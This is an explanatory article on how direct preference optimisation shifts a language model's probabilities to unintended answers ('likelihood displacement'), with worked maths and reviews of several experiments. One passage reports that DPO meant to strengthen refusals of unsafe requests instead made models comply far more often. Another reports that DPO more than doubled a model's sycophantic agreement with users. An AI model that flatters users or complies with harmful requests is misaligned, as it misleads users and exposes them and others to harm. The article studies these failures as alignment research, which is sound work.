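# Why preference optimisation of language models can produce surprising outputs, and how learning dynamics explain them

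## Preference training and the puzzle of the third answer

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or an automated judge has labelled one answer better than the other. Training widens the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and disfavoured answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers of open models still use it.

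Training with DPO can reduce the loss as intended and still leave a model giving an answer nobody wanted. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models to prefer "No" over "Never" and often saw the probability of "Yes" rise sharply, although "Yes" appeared nowhere in the training pair. Any probability that one answer loses must go to others, and the puzzle is which answers gain it and why.

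### From logits to the probability of an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities add up to one, so a training step that lowers the probability of one token must raise that of at least one other. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

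An answer usually has many tokens. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt $x$ and the tokens before it. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers take logarithms and add:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_k \log \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

The software scores an answer from the training data by teacher forcing, which means that at each position it gives the model the answer's earlier tokens, even if the model would have written different ones. Training can therefore raise or lower the probability of an answer the model would almost never generate on its own.

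A small invented example will serve throughout. A prompt has three possible answers, each a single token, and before preference training the model gives them these probabilities:

- the disfavoured answer: 0.50
- the third answer, which belongs to no training pair: 0.45
- the preferred answer: 0.05

Logits of 2.30, 2.20 and 0 produce these values, since $e^{2.30}$, $e^{2.20}$ and $e^0$ are about 10, 9 and 1, which sum to 20. Unlike the answers in this example, real answers run to many tokens, and there are so many possible answers that each has a minute probability and no experimenter can list them all to see which gained probability.

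### Supervised fine-tuning and preference pairs

Preference training normally starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train it to raise the probability of given example answers. The SFT loss for an example is the answer's negative log-probability, $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, under teacher forcing. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) reports an SFT run in which the average log-probability of the example answers rose from about −130 to about −90. This corresponds to a rise in probability from below $10^{-56}$ to roughly $10^{-39}$, so individual answers were still very unlikely even after SFT had made them vastly more likely.

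SFT needs good answers to imitate. Rafailov and colleagues point out that comparisons are often easier to collect, because a labeller who could not write an expert answer may still be able to tell which of two is better. A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a disfavoured answer $y^-$. The label only ranks these two answers against each other, so both may be good or both poor, and it gives no information about any other answer.

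### The DPO loss

RLHF, the older way to learn from such pairs, has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a score $r$. They assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a labeller picks answer 1 over answer 2 with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic function. In the second stage, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

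Rafailov and colleagues observed that the policy (the model viewed as a rule for choosing answers) which solves the second stage has a known formula. Turning that formula round expresses the reward through the language model's own probabilities, and neither the separate reward model nor the reinforcement learning is then necessary. What remains is a loss on the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

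Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training adjusts, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to answer $y$ given prompt $x$. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model, usually taken after SFT. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer sets.

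Regrouping the logarithms makes the formula easier to read. Define the margin of a pair as

$$m = \big[\log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big] - \big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)\big]$$

and the loss for that pair becomes $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$. The second bracket is constant, because the reference model is frozen. The loss therefore depends on the current model only through the difference between two log-probabilities. The code that Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his course on post-training, gives for the loss has the same structure in four lines: one difference for the trained model, one for the reference model, a subtraction, and the logistic function with its logarithm.

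In the invented example the trained model and the reference model start out identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. Suppose training continues until the preferred answer, which began at a tenth of the disfavoured answer's probability, is ten times as likely as it. The margin is then $\log 100$, about 4.6, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss is 0.489. Many different sets of probabilities fit that description:

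| | Preferred | Disfavoured | Third | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.693 |
| Outcome A | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.489 |
| Outcome B | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.945 | 0.489 |
| Outcome C | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.989 | 0.489 |

Whoever built the pair presumably wanted outcome A. In outcome C, the loss is the same, but the preferred answer is one-fifth as likely as it was before training, and the model gives the third answer nearly every time. Which outcome a real run approaches depends on factors the formula leaves out, such as how a network uses the same parameters to score different answers.

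This can also happen with other preference losses. Razin and colleagues write a family of them as functions of the same gap in log-probability, with any reference model absorbed into the function. They note that such a loss can fall even as the preferred answer's log-probability falls.

The constant $\beta$ controls how far the margin must grow before the loss flattens out. For $\sigma(\beta m)$ to reach 0.9, $\beta m$ must be about 2.2, which takes a margin of 2.2 at $\beta = 1$ and 22 at $\beta = 0.1$. A margin of 22 means that the ratio between the two answers' probabilities has shifted by a factor of about 3.5 billion. That shift would be extreme for one-token answers, but over an answer of 300 tokens it averages about 0.07 in log-probability per token. A large $\beta$ thus keeps the trained model near the reference model, and a small one allows it to move further away.

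The gradient of the loss shows what each step does. For a single pair, gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[g_+ - g_-\big]$$

Here $g_+$ is the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability with respect to the parameters, and $g_-$ is that of the disfavoured answer's. The first term in the brackets raises the probability of the preferred answer. The second term, called the negative gradient, lowers the probability of the disfavoured answer and has no counterpart in SFT. The factor in front starts at $\beta/2$ for every pair and shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs that the model already separates well contribute little. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important because the model's output could degenerate without it.

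A preference update combines two pushes, one to make the preferred answer more likely and one to make the disfavoured answer less likely. Both act on the same parameters, so they partly cancel when the two answers are similar, and the preferred answer can lose probability overall.

### Where the pairs come from

Training pairs are on-policy if the model being trained generated the answers, and off-policy if the answers came from elsewhere, such as other models, people or an older public dataset. Rafailov and colleagues recommended sampling both answers from the reference model and having people label them, but they also expected practitioners to reuse existing datasets. When the model that generated a dataset was unavailable, they first trained a reference model on the preferred answers to reduce its mismatch with the data.

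Even answers that the model itself wrote become out of date as training changes it. Online DPO deals with this by sampling new answers from the current model for every batch and having a judge pick the better and the worse.

Ren and Sutherland explain why the source of the answer pairs should matter for the probabilities. Both answers in an off-policy pair are likely to have low probability under the model, because they came from another source. An answer the model has just sampled tends to have a high probability already, and lowering a high probability has different effects from lowering a low one.

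In the invented example, if the developer draws two answers at random from the untrained model, they are the preferred and disfavoured answers only 5% of the time, and the disfavoured and third answers 45% of the time. An online judge would therefore soon have to rank the third answer, which would bring it into the loss. With a fixed off-policy pair, the third answer never enters the loss, however much probability it gains.

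### DPO in current post-training

Post-training is everything developers do to a language model after its initial training on a large body of text. DPO appeared in May 2023, but Lambert recalls that people didn't find the data and settings that made it work until about autumn that year. In 2026 it is one of several post-training stages. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) lists SFT followed by preference optimisation as one typical pattern, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning as another.

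*Olmo 3* (2025) explains why the Olmo 3 models have a DPO stage between SFT and reinforcement learning. Further SFT on reasoning traces from a stronger model, Qwen3 32B, made the Olmo model worse. The same traces became useful again when the developers paired them with much poorer ones, because the model could still learn from the contrast after imitation had stopped helping. Both responses in each pair are off-policy, meaning that the model being trained did not generate them. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using Olmo 3's preference data to train a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. A straightforward DPO run converged but made the model less accurate. The same recipe did not harm a dense model, and the developers avoided the problem by switching off the mechanisms that balance the load between sub-networks. Some disappointing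 DPO runs may therefore have causes outside the preference loss.

Other recent models use online pairs. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) apply DPO after SFT and reinforcement learning. For their 8-billion-parameter model they use only online DPO, sampling 12 answers per prompt and pairing the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. This approach produced short and brittle answers on the 70-billion-parameter model, so they added an offline stage before it, using answers from a pool of 24 models. They set $\beta$ to 25 offline and 0.1 online. These values are on different scales because the offline loss divides each log-probability by the length of the answer. For two answers of 250 tokens each, a $\beta$ of 25 with that division is equivalent to 0.1 without it.

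Preference training does not generally damage a model. In the Apertus results, the average benchmark score rose over the whole of preference training from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger. Degenerate outputs fell from 1.7% to 0.6% for the smaller model and from 10.6% to 3.3% for the larger. But the developers still had to change their recipe when online DPO caused problems at the larger size.

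Mistral's *Ministral 3* (2026) applies online DPO last, after SFT for its instruction-following models and after reinforcement learning for its reasoning models. It found the online variant particularly important against answers that never end, and it automatically marks any sampled answer that falls into an endless loop as the loser of its pair. *Limite 1B* (2026) has a short DPO run between distillation from another model and reinforcement learning. Not every pipeline includes DPO, and the eight stages of *Rufus-Air* (2026) use only SFT and various forms of reinforcement learning.

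DPO also has side effects in these newer pipelines. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during the DPO stage and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Preference pairs that set a strong model's answer against a weak model's led to more sycophantic agreement than pairs judged by a GPT model. Because the rate is an aggregate over many prompts, it does not show which answer gained probability on any one of them.

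### Two ways to explain what training does

Equilibrium analysis explains a trained model by working out which policy minimises the loss, ignoring how training reaches it. This approach suits DPO because Rafailov and colleagues derived the loss from an exact formula for the optimal policy. It requires no details about the network, but it assumes that training gets close to the minimum, and fine-tuning runs are often short. For example, online DPO on the smaller Apertus model took 948 steps and went through its prompts once.

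The other way is to follow the individual training steps. Learning dynamics is the study of how a training step on one example changes the model's predictions on others. Researchers had already applied it to other deep learning systems, such as image classifiers. Ren and Sutherland applied it to language model fine-tuning in a paper first posted in July 2024 and published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They contrasted their approach with analyses that start from the training objective, the end of training or the link with reinforcement learning. During DPO, every answer they tracked, including rewordings of both answers in the pair, lost probability, so they asked where that probability had gone.

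Ren and Sutherland's answer begins with a formula that splits the effect of one training step into separate factors. In a June talk, *Local Learning Dynamics Helps Explain (Post-)Training Behaviour*, Sutherland (2025) presented the same idea as a local understanding of training that also applies to distillation and to fine-tuning more widely. It is local because the formula is accurate for a small step from the current parameters. Applying it over hundreds of steps requires the further assumption, which Ren and Sutherland state openly, that the relative influence of examples on one another stays fairly stable.

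Equilibrium analysis of the invented example can show which final probability distributions minimise the loss, while learning dynamics can show whether the third answer's probability is above or below 0.45 after a single update.

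## What happens to the probabilities in practice

DPO lowers the probability of the disfavoured answer, as intended, but very often it also lowers the probability of the preferred answer. In 2023 Eric Mitchell, one of the method's inventors, posted training logs in which both probabilities fell. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) cites those logs for the further observation that tokens found in neither answer tended to gain probability. Razin and colleagues list six papers from 2024 that report the fall in both probabilities, which they named likelihood displacement.

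Displacement occurs when a training run reduces the preference loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred answers in the dataset. It occurs for a single pair when the log-probability of that pair's preferred answer falls.

The definition of displacement considers only the preferred answer's probability. In the invented example, outcome C counts as displacement and outcome B doesn't, because the preferred answer ends below its starting probability only in C. Yet the third answer dominates in both, and a user would hardly notice the difference. A model can therefore start giving an unwanted third answer without any displacement, and a fall in the preferred answer's probability doesn't show which answers gained what it lost.

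### The causes proposed in 2024

The early reports disagreed about why the probabilities fell. Pal and colleagues, who proposed a variant called DPO-Positive, pointed to answers with many tokens, and especially to pairs with a small edit distance, where few changes turn one answer into the other. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), Tajwar and colleagues mainly studied which training methods work best, and found that offline methods with a negative gradient learned faster than those without one. According to Razin and colleagues, Tajwar and colleagues attributed the falling probabilities to limited model capacity and to having many training examples or output tokens. Pang and colleagues also reported falling probabilities when training models to reason.

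Rafailov, Hejna, Park and Finn argued in *From r to Q* (2024) that the fall should be expected after SFT. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts, and tracked each answer's implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the change in its log-probability relative to the reference model. When they ran SFT before DPO, the implicit rewards of both answers declined while the margin between them grew. When they skipped SFT, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and that of the preferred answers stayed above zero.

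Their explanation rests on an identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. At the start of training the model equals its reference, so the average implicit reward is zero. Any change to the model makes the right-hand side negative, so answers drawn from the reference model must lose log-probability on average. If SFT on the preferred answers has made them look like typical samples from the reference model, their average log-probability has to fall too.

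The identity is exact, but the conclusion about preferred answers depends on that last condition. In outcome A of the invented example, the preferred and disfavoured answers swap their probabilities of 0.05 and 0.50. Weighted by the reference probabilities, the average change in log-probability is $0.05 \times 2.30 - 0.50 \times 2.30$, or about −1.04. The average falls, as the identity requires, even though the preferred answer becomes ten times as likely, because that answer has so little weight under the reference model. Real SFT lies somewhere between this case and a perfect fit to the preferred answers. The argument makes a fall unsurprising after SFT, but it doesn't determine how large the fall is or which answers gain probability.

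### One prompt, one token

Razin and colleagues tested these explanations in a training setup with almost no complicating factors. They selected 1,000 prompts about whether the ends justify the means from Persona, a dataset of statements that a model can agree or disagree with. Each prompt asked whether the statement was something the model would say, and the answer was a single token, such as "Yes", "Sure", "No" or "Never".

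The researchers gave OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B one pass of SFT on the 1,000 prompts with one-word answers. Then they picked one prompt at random and ran 100 steps of DPO on it with a single pair of tokens and $\beta = 0.1$. They repeated this ten times per pair with different prompts, and discarded any run whose loss rose at any step, so that unstable training couldn't explain the results. At least five runs remained in every configuration.

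In every configuration the preferred token lost substantial probability at some point. The table gives the average largest fall between any two steps, the average change from the start of training to step 100, and the other tokens that gained most noticeably. A dash means that in all or nearly all runs the preferred token was not among the three largest gainers at step 100.

| Model | Preferred over disfavoured | Largest fall | Start to step 100 | Notable gainers |
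|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | +0.18 | " Yes", " yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | – | " No"; "Yes", " Yes", " yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | +0.71 | " Yes", " yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | +0.84 | "no", " No"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | – | "yes", " yes", " Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | +0.86 | "sure", " Sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

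Many of the tokens that gain probability are other spellings of the preferred word. A vocabulary has separate tokens for "Yes", "yes" and " Yes" with a leading space, and the DPO loss on a pair includes only one of them. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but by step 100 " yes" had gained 0.69 and "yes" 0.26. A reader would still see the model agree with the statement, as the preference label was meant to teach.

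Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are substantially worse, for instance because they have the opposite meaning. In one catastrophic case, OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never". After five steps of training on these two negative answers, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, and "Yes" was among the top three gainers in all eight surviving runs.

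The model output yes only temporarily. By step 25 the token " no" had gained 0.90, and at step 100 " no" and " No" had gained 0.40 and 0.44, so the model ended up outputting no with a different token. The importance of this depends on when training stops. Ordinary DPO uses each pair only once or a few times, so the early steps of this experiment may be closer to practice than the later ones, although in an ordinary run thousands of other pairs also affect the same parameters.

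The start-to-finish column also complicates the headline numbers, because the preferred token finished above its starting probability in four of the six configurations. When OLMo-1B was learning to prefer "Yes" over "No", for example, the probability of "Yes" rose from about 0.09 to 0.96 and then fell to 0.27, still three times its starting value. By definition, these four configurations show no displacement over the full 100 steps. They do show it between the peak and the trough, and the loss fell throughout that stretch.

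Some of the catastrophic gains were also rare. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the words "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were each among the largest gainers at step 5 in only one of five runs. By step 25, "Sure" was the largest gainer in every run. The evidence for a systematic shift to the opposite meaning is much stronger for OLMo-1B than for the other two models.

### Which explanations survive

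With one prompt and one-token answers, there are no other training examples to interfere and no long sequence of shared words. Limited model capacity is also an unlikely cause, since a network with a billion parameters has ample room to fit one preference between two tokens. So none of these factors is necessary for the probability to fall, though they may make the fall larger. Tajwar and colleagues observed larger falls with more training examples.

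To check the role of SFT, Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment on base models without SFT. The preferred token's probability still fell. When the models were trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", it dropped from 0.94 to 0.10 in Llama-3-8B and from 0.86 to 0.28 in Gemma-2B. Training Gemma-2B to prefer "No" over "Never" again shifted probability to "Yes", which gained 0.40 on average after five steps and was among the tokens that gained most in seven of ten runs. Both the fall and the catastrophic shift to a token of opposite meaning can therefore happen without SFT.

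SFT does change the results, however. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never" without SFT first, the largest fall in the probability of "No" was smaller, from 0.98 to 0.85, and no token of opposite meaning stood out among those that gained probability. The most quoted example of catastrophic displacement therefore depended on a preceding SFT stage, although similar cases occur without one. This fits the Reddit experiment in *From r to Q*, where SFT also changed how the implicit rewards behaved.

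The researchers also replaced DPO with identity preference optimisation (IPO), which uses a squared loss on the same difference of log-probabilities. OLMo-1B behaved much as before. The probability of "No" fell from 0.88 to 0.01 when paired with "Never", and by step 25 the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.50. Gemma-2B's probabilities hardly changed, with falls of 0.01 and 0.03, but the researchers had to use a learning rate ten times lower to keep IPO stable, and that alone could explain the difference.

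### Refusals that became compliance

One-token answers are easy to sort into benign and catastrophic. Long answers are much harder to sort, because a great many could gain probability and most are neither clearly as good as the preferred answer nor clearly worse. Razin and colleagues therefore chose a task in which the two outcomes are easy to tell apart, because a model either refuses a harmful request or complies with it.

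The experiment trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 85% of 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. Both models had already learned to refuse many such requests. Each model generated two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and when both answers were of the same type, a reward model chose the better one. The pairs were on-policy at the start of training, and the only aim was to make the models refuse unsafe requests.

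The models already refused most of the time, so they gave two refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. On those prompts, DPO raised the probability of one refusal relative to the other, but did not compare either with a compliant answer.

After one pass through the data, the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The log-probability of the preferred refusals also fell, and on some prompts where a model had originally written two refusals, it now complied.

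This result goes further than the one-token experiment because it measures what the models wrote when sampled. A drop in the log-probability of one refusal could be harmless if the model produced other refusals instead. Here the model shifted to a different kind of behaviour, even though on the prompts with two refusals the response labelled as preferred was itself a refusal.

In two follow-up runs, training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate as much as training on the full dataset did, and so did training only on pairs of two non-refusals. The drop is more puzzling for the refusal pairs, where both the preferred and the disfavoured answer were the desired behaviour, than for the non-refusal pairs, which reward the model for a compliant answer.

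The researchers also trained on off-policy pairs, each pairing a human-labelled refusal with a human-labelled non-refusal. The preferred answers gained log-probability and the refusal rate did not fall, which suggests that the choice of pairs caused the harm. The learning rate may also have contributed, because it was $10^{-6}$ in the off-policy runs and $5 \times 10^{-6}$ in the damaging runs. But training at the higher rate on a small subset of the original pairs, whose two answers had dissimilar representations in the model, raised the refusal rate, so the learning rate alone can't account for the drop.

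The higher learning rate limits how well these numbers apply to other training setups. The researchers chose the largest rate that still reduced the training loss, about eight times the rate in the more typical DPO run on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model described next. Training on the same pairs at a lower rate might have led to the loss of fewer refusals.

### Prompts outside the training data

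A fall in probability on the training pairs could be limited to the answers used directly in training. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked at held-out pairs instead. They started from a Llama 3-8B model after SFT and trained it for one pass on UltraFeedback. In this public dataset, various language models answer the same prompts and GPT-4 helps rank the answers, so the pairs are off-policy for the Llama model.

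Before DPO, the log-probabilities of the preferred and disfavoured test answers clustered near the top of the range. DPO spread them out, moving many to much lower values. Some parts of the distribution rose, but the average fell for both kinds of answer. Displacement therefore also occurred on prompts the model never saw in preference training.

Yang and colleagues also measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, on the preferred test answers. It was 19.0 after DPO and 4.5 after their own variant, which weakens the push against the disfavoured answer. A perplexity of 19.0 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 5%, and 4.5 to about 22%. Over a 200-token answer, the log-probabilities differ by nearly 290. Both models were preference-trained, so the comparison shows how much this push matters, but not how far DPO moved the model from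 its SFT starting point.

They attribute the fall to pairs whose answers mean nearly the same thing, and quote two examples from UltraFeedback. In one, the preferred and disfavoured answers are both "Female." That pair can't contribute to the fall, because identical answers produce identical gradients, which cancel exactly. The other example is more informative. Both answers say that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and the preferred one adds only that Dan is the protagonist, so training has to separate two sentences that share almost all of their words and meaning.

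DPO raised the models' benchmark scores even though it left them assigning so little probability to good answers. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions marked by a stronger model, Llama 3-8B rose from 5.64 to 6.51 and Qwen 2-7B from 5.88 to 6.88. The variant with the perplexity of 4.5 scored 6.44 on Llama, only slightly below plain DPO despite a fourfold difference in perplexity. Other settings of the variant beat DPO, and Yang and colleagues describe DPO's answers as longer and less meaningful.

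One reason is that the two measurements involve different answers. Perplexity is computed on a fixed text under teacher forcing, while MT-Bench scores what the model itself writes. If DPO moves probability from the dataset's preferred answers to other good ones, perplexity rises while quality holds or improves. That would be benign displacement on a large scale, though a general score can also hide bad third answers on particular prompts.

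### Unseen answers in a toy model and in mathematics

Yan and colleagues built a toy model small enough for them to list every answer that gained probability, which isn't possible in any of these experiments on long answers. It has four prompts and ten answers, and a three-layer network outputs a probability for each answer. Four answers appear in the training pairs as preferred, four appear as disfavoured, and two never appear. At the start, each of the eight training answers has a probability of 0.12, which leaves 0.04 for the two unseen answers together.

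They trained the network with DPO for 500 passes through the data. At first, the preferred answers became more probable and the disfavoured answers less probable, as intended. Later, the preferred answers also started to become less probable, while the unseen answers became more probable. Razin and colleagues also found a rise followed by a fall in their one-token experiment, which used a different kind of network and a different choice of answers.

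The results depended on the answers' starting probabilities. Yan and colleagues imitated off-policy answers by starting them at 0.02 instead of 0.12. When both the preferred and disfavoured answers started high, as on-policy answers would, the best answer peaked at about 0.6 and little probability moved to the unseen ones. The toy model deliberately exaggerates the effect by going through the same few pairs hundreds of times.

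They then ran the same comparison on real models, Baichuan2-13B and Baichuan2-33B, with problems from the MATH dataset. For the on-policy data, the 33B model wrote eight answers to each problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst. For the off-policy data, the preferred answers were the dataset's own solutions, and the disfavoured answers came from the weaker Qwen1.5-7B. The table shows the change in log-probability per token for the preferred answers, and the share of held-out MATH problems on which GPT-4 gave the trained model full marks. Before DPO, that share was 6.0% for the 13B model and 25.7% for the 33B model.

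| Preferred from | Disfavoured from | Change, 13B | Change, 33B | Full marks, 13B | Full marks, 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | −0.0500 | −0.0026 | 7.9% | 29.9% |
| Dataset | Baichuan2-33B | +0.0511 | +0.1580 | 4.8% | 29.2% |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen1.5-7B | +0.0675 | +0.0021 | 4.3% | 28.2% |
| Dataset | Qwen1.5-7B | +0.0851 | +0.0565 | 3.2% | 28.6% |

The preferred answers lost probability only when both answers came from Baichuan2-33B. This setting also gave the best results for both models, and for the 13B model it was the only one of the four that improved the MATH score. Here displacement occurred without visible harm, while the three settings that avoided it did worse. Yan and colleagues attribute the good result to the disfavoured answers losing probability more slowly in this setting than in the others.

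The drops look small because they are averages per token. Over a 300-token answer, a drop of 0.05 per token makes the whole answer about three million times less likely. For the 33B model, the corresponding drop leaves the answer a little under half as likely as before.

The 13B run is also less on-policy than its label suggests. The 33B model's own answers had an average log-probability per token of −0.36 under that model and −0.92 under the 13B model, or typical token probabilities of about 0.70 and 0.40. The larger fall thus occurred in the 13B model, which hadn't written the answers.

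These results only partly fit the toy model. The toy model predicts that the probabilities of preferred and disfavoured answers eventually both fall, but in three of the four real settings the probability of the preferred answers rose. A single pass through the data may have been too short for the later phase to begin. The measurements on the real models also cover only the two labelled answers, so they can't show whether unseen answers became more likely, as they did in the toy model.

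Whether the pairs are on-policy doesn't determine whether displacement occurs either. Displacement occurred with on-policy pairs in both the refusal and mathematics experiments, but the model lost many of its refusals in the first and scored better in the second. The off-policy UltraFeedback pairs also produced displacement, while off-policy pairs of a refusal and a non-refusal didn't. A pair of refusals and a pair of near-identical sentences about a coke have different origins, but the two answers in each pair are very similar.

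### Displacement and squeezing are separate claims

Displacement is the observed fall in the preferred answer's probability during training. To explain it, Ren and Sutherland propose a squeezing effect, in which pushing down an unlikely answer moves probability to whichever answer was already most likely. Yan and colleagues instead conclude that the lost probability disperses at random over unseen answers. Observing the fall isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

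To decide, we would need to know how likely the gaining answers were before training. Razin and colleagues tabulate how much each token gained, but not its earlier rank. For the toy model, Yan and colleagues plot the average of the only two unseen answers, which would look the same whether one received all of the gain or both gained equally.

The refusal experiment doesn't fit a simple version of either account well. Llama-3-8B-Instruct initially refused about three-quarters of the time, so refusing was its most common behaviour, and it became less common with training. However, squeezing describes individual tokens at each position in an answer, while the refusal rate combines many different answers, including the refusals that training pushed down. On-policy answers also start out fairly likely, and squeezing should be strongest when training pushes down an answer the model would almost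 never have given.

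## What the minimum of the loss determines and what it leaves open

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from an exact formula for the best policy. With ideal data, only one policy minimises the loss, and an answer gains probability only if its reward is high enough. But with the data developers usually have, many policies reduce the loss equally well, including some that give the third answer nearly every time.

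### The best policy for a given reward

The second stage of RLHF looks for a policy that earns a high reward without moving far from the reference model. For a single prompt, which the notation leaves out, it maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward of answer $y$. To find the maximum, consider the policy

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

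in which $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this for the reward in $J$ leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the single best policy. It is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

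An answer therefore gains probability when its reward is above $\beta \log Z$ and loses probability when its reward is below it. This threshold depends on the rewards of all the answers, so a good answer can become less likely even at the exact optimum if better ones exist.

DPO uses the same formula in reverse. Only the difference between two rewards matters under the Bradley–Terry model, so the term $\beta\log Z$ cancels and the chance that a labeller picks $y^+$ over $y^-$ is $\sigma(\beta m)$, with $m$ the margin of $\pi^*$. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, write the result as a ratio:

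$$\frac{\pi^*(y^+)}{\pi^*(y^-)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of labellers who prefer $y^+$. In the invented example the reference ratio is 0.1. If 60% of labellers prefer $y^+$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal ratio is $0.1 \times 1.5^{10}$, or about 5.8. With $\beta = 1$ it is 0.15, so even a perfectly trained model would give the disfavoured answer more often.

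DPO recovers $\pi^*$ exactly only if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and there are enough labels to determine $\alpha$ for every pair that labellers compare. The network must also be able to represent any distribution over answers, and training must reach the minimum. The comparisons must link every pair of answers, directly or through a chain of other comparisons.

Under these conditions, each comparison fixes the ratio between two answers' probabilities, and chains of comparisons fix the remaining ratios. Because the probabilities must sum to one, these ratios determine every probability. The minimum does not depend on how often each pair appears. If the comparisons form unlinked groups, the loss fixes the ratios inside each group but not how much probability each group receives. In the invented example, the third answer is a group of its own.

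### Two policies with the same loss

The table below compares outcome B from the earlier table with a new outcome, D, in which training has worked as the developer hoped. Its last column gives the reward the third answer would need for the policy to be optimal at $\beta = 0.1$, on a scale where the disfavoured answer has a reward of 0 and the preferred answer 0.46.

| | Preferred | Disfavoured | Third | Loss | Reward of third |
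|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome D | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.489 | 0.05 |
| Outcome B | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.945 | 0.489 | 0.53 |

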